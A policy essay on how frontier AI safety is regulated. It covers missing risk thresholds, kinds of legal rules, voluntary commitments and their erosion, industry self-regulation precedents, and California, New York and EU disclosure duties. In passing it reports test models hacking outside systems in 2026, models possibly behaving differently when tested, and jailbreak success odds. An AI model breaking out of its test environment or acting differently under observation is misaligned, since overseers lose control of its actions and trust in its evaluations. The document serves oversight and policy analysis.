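Even a perfect measurement of a model's capabilities wouldn't show whether its developer had done enough to make it safe. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts meant to trick it, but nobody has set a pass mark for that test, and it isn't obvious how to set one.

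If each such prompt independently has an 8.5% chance of working, someone who tries 20 prompts has a chance of 1 − 0.915^20, or about 83%, of getting at least one answer. Real attackers may do better because they learn from failures, or worse because filters and account bans stop them early. A single refusal rate can't capture these effects. A rate that is adequate for phishing emails might also be far too low for biological weapons.

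The law mostly leaves judgments about acceptable risk to developers. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify that a company has met the definition. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) observes that the Act's criteria are often abstract and leave part of the assessment of concrete risks to companies. Relying on companies is understandable because they know their systems best, but it lets them define the standard by which a regulator will judge them.

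### The state of technical standards

Technical standards usually fill such gaps. A law can require electrical appliances to be safe and leave engineers to agree on how thick the insulation should be. The available standards for frontier AI deal mainly with how to organise the work and describe the tests.

In the United States, CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and later released draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. In January 2026 CAISI issued draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests. Such guidance can make results easier to compare and repeat, but it doesn't establish how much risk is acceptable. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, according to the California Assembly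 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but few such standards exist for many frontier risks.

The EU gives standards more legal weight. A company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the AI Act. The Commission describes the Code of Practice as a temporary tool until such standards exist for general-purpose models, and companies that follow the Code do not get the same presumption. If the standards are late or unsatisfactory, the Commission can write common specifications itself.

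Unfinished standards can delay legal duties. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, partly because their standards were not ready. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that some of these duties now start in December 2027 and others in August 2028. The postponement does not affect the duties for frontier models, which already apply without harmonised standards.

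The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols". Yet the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluators may initially use inconsistent methods, and promises to take this into account during enforcement. The Commission may eventually write a common approach, but its evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

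The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) released ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation manages AI. A company can obtain a certificate that it has such a system, but the certificate does not show that its models will refuse to help with an attack or stay inside a sealed test environment.

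Standards for auditors of AI developers are also at an early stage. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. They warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise without high standards.

### Three ways to write the same rule

Legislators can still choose what kind of rule to write. One risk a rule could address is that a model under test will break into someone else's computers, which was the risk behind the 2026 breaches.

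A prescriptive rule specifies what the developer must do:

> A developer shall test a frontier model's hacking abilities only on computers that have no connection to the public internet.

A prescriptive rule might require that the computers used for certain tests not be connected to the internet. An inspector can check this fairly easily, and a developer knows exactly what to build. But the developer could get around the rule by putting the test computers on an internal network with another machine that is connected to the internet, or by calling the exercise a coding test. The rule might also prevent a useful, well-supervised test that needs internet access. Prescriptive rules work best where engineers already agree on the right precaution, such as keeping complete records of what a model did.

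An outcome rule specifies the result and leaves the method to the developer:

> A developer shall ensure that no frontier model under test gains unauthorised access to another person's computer system.

This clause gets closer to what the public cares about, and it lets a developer improve its methods without waiting for a new law. But a careless company complies as long as it is lucky enough to avoid a violation. It also has a reason not to look for violations. Anthropic found its breaches only by going back through its test records, and under this clause alone, a company that never searched would appear to have a better record.

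A legislature could express a safety requirement as a probability, for example by requiring that fewer than 1 in 10,000 test runs lead to a breach. If a developer observes no breaches in n independent runs, it can be 95% confident that the true breach rate is below about 3/n. It would therefore need roughly 30,000 runs without a breach to show that it met this requirement. Even then, the result would apply only to similar models and tests, and a new model could make it obsolete.

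A process duty requires the developer to follow a procedure:

> Before testing a frontier model that can run code, a developer must assess the risk of unauthorised access to outside systems, record its reasons, and obtain a senior officer's written approval.

Requiring companies to produce a signed safety assessment avoids the need for a numerical measure of safety that nobody can calculate, and leaves a record for an inspector to examine. But a company could meet the requirement by copying the last assessment, changing the date and having a busy executive sign it. The executive might approve every test for years without asking how the sandbox works.

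Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). They must also give the people responsible suitable staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The requirement for resources makes it harder for a firm to defend appointing someone without the means to do the job. Officials can check whether a firm has provided a budget much more easily than whether it has a healthy risk culture.

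Process duties currently suit most of frontier safety best, provided that someone with authority can question the developer's reasoning and compare it with the test records. A few prescriptive rules, such as a requirement to keep those records and search them for breaches, would make that inspection possible. Penalties for actual harm would still be useful, because a company can complete all its paperwork correctly and still run a dangerous test.

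### Regulating before measurements are mature

The history of drug regulation suggests that legislators need not wait for the science of measuring AI safety to improve. Drug laws created a demand for evidence, and testing methods improved along with them. In 1938 the US Congress required drug companies to submit evidence that a new medicine was safe before selling it. The randomised trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, which helped establish the modern method of testing drugs, came a decade later. Congress began requiring proof that drugs worked in 1962.

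Congress regulated steamboat boilers long before the engineering was settled, but inspection achieved little without a meaningful test. An 1838 law required inspections but gave inspectors little guidance on how to judge a boiler, and boilers kept exploding. A stronger law in 1852 required pressure tests, limited operating pressure and created a proper inspection service. American engineers did not publish their first national boiler code until 1915.

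Safety tests are in some respects harder to write into law for frontier AI than for boilers. A model may behave differently when it is being tested, and its failures can be harder to notice than an explosion. Models also change much faster than boilers did, so a detailed test written into a statute could be out of date within a year. To avoid this, legislators can put the basic duties in the statute and let a regulator update the tests. They could also start with existing evidence. Anthropic found three breaches in its test records within a day of starting to look, and a regulator could have asked for the same search months earlier.

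## Voluntary commitments and how well firms have kept them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. Much frontier AI safety work still depends on such promises, including many of the tests and records a regulator would want to inspect.

Voluntary commitments differ in how easily a company can change or ignore them. A company's own safety framework is the easiest to change, because the company can publish a new version at any time. Companies can also make joint pledges. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which they promised to develop good safety practices and share information about risks. Amazon and Meta joined later. If a member ignores a joint pledge, its competitors can complain, though they may keep quiet if they are ignoring it too. When companies make a pledge to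 a government, officials can ask about progress, criticise a company publicly, or threaten to legislate.

Breaking any of these promises is not in itself an offence, but misleading people can be. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives consumers, and investors can sue over false statements about a business. But someone first has to show that the company broke its promise, which is hard when the promise is vague.

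### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. *Private Sector Helps Lead the Way* (2023), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, described the commitments as part of a wider effort that also included executive action and legislation. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues.

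They promised to:

- test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, using both their own staff and outsiders;
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- encourage outsiders to find and report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety testing of significant new models;
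- prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- use advanced AI on major problems such as disease and climate change.

Some of these commitments are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a report on a new model. It is far harder to say what would count as failing to "prioritise" research, since a company could claim to do so with two researchers on the subject or two hundred. Several of the promises also covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other best models available in mid-2023, and the companies set no deadlines.

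The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more specific. The signatories included companies from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, and four more companies joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

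That last promise went further than anything in the 2023 commitments. But each company chose its own thresholds and decided whether a model had crossed them, and the signatories created no organization to check their decisions.

### The White House Accord of 2026

The third major pledge to a government came after the summer's breaches. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

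Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, drafted the accord and circulated it before a lunch at the White House, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments.

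Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four "layers" of control that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
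2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this, receives reports from the auditors and the internal teams, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The first layer covers training, where the law is weakest. A company that followed it would try to prevent breaches like those of the summer, whether or not it released the model. The accord also gives the board a specific job, so directors would find it harder to say afterwards that nobody had told them about a problem. However, the auditor's reports go to the board, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish them.

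The accord contains no penalty. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". He said on the same day that the government would not support "guardrails" or other restrictions on AI. The signatories were slightly more open to regulation, writing that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time.

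Opinions differed on how much the accord had achieved. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Zuckerberg both described it as only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Alex Pascal, a critic at the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told the Associated Press that only strong liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

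The accord originally had no timetable either. In early October Trump announced a task force to lead the administration's work on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that its members include the vice-president and the treasury secretary. Clayton is the director of national intelligence. In December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists:

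| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum in-house standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is complying |

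The dates make the accord much easier to check. By New Year's Day, reporters will be able to ask each company to name its auditor. But as Stan notes, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, give the auditor very little to look at, and still meet its own deadline. The wording on the board committee is looser still, because a company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has technically kept its promise.

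*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the six companies already followed several of the practices in the accord. OpenAI's existing internal controls failed when its models broke into Hugging Face. For companies like OpenAI, the accord will help mainly if the auditors find weaknesses that the companies' own staff have missed. It may help more at companies with less developed safety practices.

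### What voluntary action achieved

Companies developed most of the basic tools of frontier safety before any law required them. OpenAI published a long system card with GPT-4 in March 2023, describing how outside experts had tested whether the model would help with chemical weapons, hacking and other dangerous activities. Anthropic published its first safety framework that September. Companies also voluntarily let government institutes test their models before release.

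The Seoul commitments had a visible effect. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft all published safety frameworks in early February 2025, in the days before the Paris summit. Some of them would probably have written one eventually, but the timing suggests that the deadline mattered. By the end of 2025, ten months after the deadline, only 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, but this was still a large increase from mid-2023, when no company had one.

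The frameworks sometimes led companies to take costly precautions. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and extra filters to stop it from helping with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's framework required these safeguards because the company could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it had not established that it was. OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as potentially Critical in August 2026 followed the same reasoning.

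Companies have also disclosed embarrassing facts that they could have kept to themselves. Anthropic announced breaches that two of the victims had not noticed, and Meta has since disclosed a testing incident of its own. More companies are also answering questions from outsiders. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's safety survey for the first time in 2025.

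The frameworks also made legislation easier, because once a dozen companies had written one, none could plausibly say that it was impossible.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most systematic test of whether companies kept their promises. It breaks the eight commitments of 2023 into detailed criteria and scores all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

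The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%, so the other ten firms must have averaged less than 50%.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. But the score measures disclosure as well as conduct, so a company with excellent security that says nothing about it would get the same zero as a company with none. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about how they protect their most valuable property.

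Neither the researchers nor anyone else relying on public information can tell the two possibilities apart. The study concludes that, two years after companies made their promises, what they have done to keep many of them "remains highly uncertain". The researchers attribute this to the design of the commitments, which the White House announced without a way to monitor them or report progress to the public, and which were often worded too vaguely to show what a company had to do.

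The scores therefore show that an outsider could confirm only about half of what the researchers looked for, not that companies broke half of their promises. For a government deciding whether to rely on a promise, this difference matters less than it might seem.

A promise can also fail even when it contains an exact number. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, over four years. It dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never gave it anything close to 20%. Outsiders learned this only because former staff talked to reporters.

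### Late and missing safety reports

Reporting on new models is a better test of whether firms keep their commitments than security is, because anyone can compare a report's date with the model's release date. In 2023 the companies agreed to publish reports, including safety test results, for "all new significant model public releases" within the scope of the commitments.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025. It published a short model card on 16 April and a fuller report at the end of that month. Google said the first release was experimental and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

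Google's explanation has some basis, because companies do learn from limited releases. But members of the public were already using the model, and its risks did not depend on Google's label. If a company can postpone its report by calling a release experimental, it can decide for itself when the promise applies.

OpenAI released its deep research tool, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. It released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. A spokesperson told *TechCrunch* that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". This may well have been true, and writing a long safety report for every minor update would be wasteful, but OpenAI was deciding for itself what its promise covered.

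xAI was slower. It published a draft safety framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and promised a revised version within three months. That deadline passed in May without one. In July it released Grok 4, which it described as the most intelligent model in the world, with no safety report. Researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. The finished framework and a model card for Grok 4 both appeared on 20 August, about six weeks after the release. xAI had not signed the 2023 commitments, so the late model card broke no promise to the White House, but it had missed a date that it set for itself.

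In all of these cases except GPT-4.1, the company eventually published a report. Public criticism, the only pressure available, may have helped. A report published weeks late is still useful to researchers, but it can't help anyone decide whether to use the model in the meantime, or let outsiders object before millions of people have access.

### Weaker promises to pause

Pausing training is the biggest sacrifice a developer can promise to make. A company that pauses can lose its lead, and it will need to pause exactly when it has an unusually powerful model and the most to gain from continuing.

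Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

Anthropic made the clearest change. In the first version of its framework, in September 2023, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It dropped this as a general promise in version 3.0, in February 2026, but said it would still delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and the risks were serious enough.

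Anthropic's reason, given in the same document, was that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

OpenAI had made a similar change earlier. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, set a rule for release: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed". The score measured the risk that remained after OpenAI had added its safeguards. In April 2025 the company replaced these scores with a requirement that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It also added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without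 comparable safeguards.

OpenAI explained the exception as a response to changes in the industry and attached conditions to it. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The promise to announce any adjustment is the most useful limit because outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps it, while OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the other conditions.

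The companies' argument has some merit, because a pause by one developer does less good if its rivals continue, and competition makes every promise of this kind harder to keep. But that was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made its original promise. The promise was valuable because it committed the company in advance to something that would later be difficult. An outsider who relied on it in 2023, perhaps a legislator who decided that a law was unnecessary, had no way to hold Anthropic to it in 2026.

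Weaker promises have not always led to weaker conduct. After its two-week training pause in the summer of 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". These decisions were costly, but the two-week pause came after OpenAI had seen that its controls were inadequate. Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI passed up an earlier chance to slow down.

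The Future of Life Institute's index also gives each company an overall grade, from A (best) to F (fail). A panel of experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with a C each, and Meta, with a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI had received a C+ in the previous edition, in December 2025.

Companies did best at sharing information, where Anthropic received a B+. They did worst at what the institute calls existential safety, roughly whether a company has a credible plan for keeping control of AI much more capable than today's. No company scored above a D+ on existential safety.

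The grades deserve some caution because they depend on the panel's judgment, and a different panel might well have given Anthropic a B or a D. The institute is also a campaigner, and in 2023 it organised a well-known open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. The finding about promises to pause is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets it as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have built a lasting replacement.

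The signatories of the White House Accord include both the company with the highest grade in the ranking and one that failed, xAI. The gap between them could narrow if both applied the same four layers of control and someone checked that they had.

### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves, with very different results. Two American schemes are especially useful comparisons because each began after a disaster that threatened the whole industry.

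In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, owned the plant. Public trust in chemical companies collapsed, and in 1988 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to commit to principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to local communities.

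For more than a decade after it began, the programme relied mostly on members to report their own progress. It did not require an outsider to verify the reports, and the association did not expel companies for failing to follow the codes.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They used data for 1987 to 1996 from the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database to which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals. They compared each factory's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those expected from a factory of its size in the same industry.

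King and Lenox found that the companies in Responsible Care were dirtier to begin with than comparable companies outside it, and then improved more slowly. They concluded that some companies had probably joined for the reputation without doing the work, and that industries find it hard to regulate themselves without explicit sanctions.

Later research supports this for pollution but not for accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, estimated that members' plants increased their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a second study, they found that membership greatly reduced accidents. A likely explanation is that accidents are expensive for the company, while much of the cost of pollution falls on other people. If so, companies used the programme where it served their own interests.

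This suggests that frontier AI developers will more reliably keep promises that protect their own business, such as promises to prevent the theft of their models, than promises that mainly protect others. The breaches of 2026 are a mixed case because they harmed outsiders and embarrassed the developers.

The nuclear industry's scheme was much stricter. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined.

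INPO sends teams of experienced engineers, including staff on loan from other companies, to inspect each plant roughly every two years. They watch operators at work, interview staff, examine records and give the plant a grade. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO reported the grades at a private annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to face other chief executives who knew it. The industry's insurer also considered the grades when setting premiums.

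Peer pressure sometimes failed until the government stepped in. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little. In March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the owner's board bluntly that the company's management was at fault, and its two most senior executives left.

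American reactors became much more reliable over the following two decades and had far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Still, nobody has found a failure in the nuclear industry like the one King and Lenox found in chemicals.

Several differences help explain this. INPO sent its own inspectors, while Responsible Care accepted members' own reports. A bad INPO grade affected a plant's insurance and its chief executive's standing among colleagues. A chemical company that neglected the codes could stay in the association and keep advertising its membership. INPO also had the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

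The nuclear companies also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Most sold electricity in their own areas at prices set by state officials, so they could share safety information without losing customers to each other. They also believed that another serious accident anywhere might turn the public against every reactor in the country, which is why Rees called them hostages of each other. Chemical companies competed more directly, and people who worried about one company's pesticide plant did not necessarily want to close another company's paint factory.

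Frontier developers compete fiercely, like the chemical companies, but they resemble the nuclear operators in that there are only a few of them and a catastrophe at one could bring strict rules on all. The accord gives them independent auditors and board committees, which Responsible Care lacked for years. But each company chooses its own auditor, so nobody will necessarily inspect all six in the same way or be able to compare them. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could use those meetings to create a shared team of inspectors and show each chief executive how the others scored, as INPO does, without waiting for Congress.

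## Duties to publish a safety plan and follow it

The lightest way to make a company's safety promises binding is to let it write its own plan, but legally require it to publish the plan, follow it and describe it truthfully. Privacy policies have long worked much like this in the United States. A company largely chooses what to tell users about their data, but regulators can punish it if the policy is false.

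California's SB 53 requires developers it covers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and New York has largely copied the law. In the EU, the regulator can also assess whether the plan is good enough.

### What developers must publish under SB 53

SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. The $500 million revenue test for a "large" developer includes the revenue of affiliates, so a rich company can't escape the heavier duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary.

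The enacted text, in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects:

- using national, international and industry standards;
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
- applying safeguards when the tests point to a catastrophic risk;
- reviewing tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
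- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework;
- protecting the weights of unreleased models;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents, the serious events it must report to the state;
- making sure through internal governance that staff carry out these processes;
- managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models.

The developer must also "implement" and "comply with" the framework, which makes breaking its own rules an offence.

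A large developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A company can therefore still weaken its promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its general promise to pause, but it has to do so openly. However, the text appears to let a change take effect before it is published, so a developer might relax a rule, release a model the next day, and explain the change almost a month later.

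The transparency report covers a single model and must be published before or at its release. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that contains all this is enough. A substantially modified version of an existing model also needs a report.

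This rule addresses the late reports of 2025. Under SB 53, for example, Google could not justify a late report by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental, because a release to the public counts as deployment whatever the company calls it.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers must also tell the truth about whether they follow their frameworks. A false or misleading statement is exempt if it was made reasonably and in good faith. Developers can redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

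### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 does not require any official to visit developers and check that they follow their frameworks, so employees may be the state's best source of information. The law protects a "covered employee", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

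Suppose an engineer on a testing team learns that the company skipped an evaluation its framework promises. She can tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish her or use a contract to keep her quiet. If it fires her and she sues, she must show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

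Large developers must also run an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. They must send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, withholding each report from any officer or director accused in it.

The protection has some large gaps. Legislators removed contractors from it late in the process, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, so someone at an outside testing company such as Irregular would probably not qualify. Employees in other jobs can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law, but that law is less helpful if the danger they have noticed is legal. Journalists are not on the list of people an employee may tell, so SB 53 gives no specific protection to people like the former OpenAI staff who told reporters about the safety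 team's missing computing power.

### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators would amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that most of them bring the act closer to SB 53. The amended section on publication, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.

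The act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53, the same ten subjects, and the same 30-day deadline for publishing changes. But a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, while a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. One vague sentence on outside testing could therefore be harder to defend in New York.

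New York also creates an office within its Department of Financial Services to run the law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets this office write rules and consider further publication requirements. Every two years, a large developer must file a statement with the office naming its main owners and contacts for official questions, and can be fined $1,000 a day if it fails to file. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. These requirements are useful because they fund a staff whose job is to know who the developers are. California has no equivalent office that can make rules about what frameworks contain.

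The New York act has no whistleblower provisions of its own, and it does not let private citizens sue over violations.

### What the EU regulator receives

The EU Code of Practice requires similar documents, but companies send them mainly to the regulator. A company that has signed the Code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its safety framework within five business days of adopting it. The framework must define levels of risk, explain which levels the company considers acceptable and why, and estimate when the company's models might reach the next level.

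The company must also send the AI Office a report on each model by the time it puts the model on the market, although it can send an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The report must justify the release by explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold, so officials have specific conditions to check later. For example, a company might argue that a model is safe because it can't carry out a cyberattack without expert help. If a customer then shows that it can, the company has to reconsider.

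Signatories to the EU's code of practice have to publish only summaries of their safety documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can leave out sensitive information. Outsiders can compare California's documents more easily, but the EU's are more useful to someone investigating a particular company.

Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Under those duties, a company in the EU can follow its safety plan and still break the law if the plan is inadequate. For example, the AI Office could find that the company's tests were too weak to assess a risk properly, even if it ran every test it had promised.

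The EU's general whistleblowing directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is also broader in that it protects contractors as well as employees.

### Deception and statements to investors

Promises about safety could have legal consequences before SB 53. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and likely to affect their choices. Since the late 1990s, the commission has used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook settled one such case with an order that took effect in 2012. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, for violating the order.

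The rule is harder to apply to safety frameworks. Few people read a developer's framework before choosing a chatbot, so a developer could argue that a false statement in it did not influence anyone. A company that openly changes its policy also does not deceive anyone about the new version.

State laws can be easier to use. California's unfair competition law prohibits business practices that are likely to deceive the public, and the state does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June 2026. Four of its ten claims allege deceptive or unfair practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*, and the suit also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

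Securities law protects investors by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling shares, including shares in private companies. A fraud claim normally requires proof that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. But when a company first offers shares to the public, investors can sue it over a material falsehood in its registration document without proving intent.

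After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the company of misleading investors about the aircraft's safety. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. A frontier developer that told investors it monitored every training run, while knowing that it did not, would risk a similar case. Vague statements carry much less legal risk. Courts often dismiss claims based on phrases such as "we take safety seriously", on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on them.

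SB 53 strengthens all of these laws by requiring companies to publish safety plans. A company that never publishes a plan cannot break one or lie about it. Once it does publish, investigators can compare its statements with its conduct. SB 53 also leaves other legal remedies in place, so a state lawyer can choose whichever law fits best.

### A weak plan that the company follows perfectly

A developer could follow its published safety plan even if the plan requires very little. For example, the plan might promise one test for biological weapons before each release, with questions written by the developer's own staff, and treat a model as dangerous only if it answers every question correctly. It might also promise to use outside evaluators "where appropriate", and the developer might never use them. The developer could still do everything the plan describes, publish an accurate report and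 release the model.

This developer does not appear to have broken SB 53. According to the committee's analysis, the law requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a developer may comply by honestly saying that it barely manages them.

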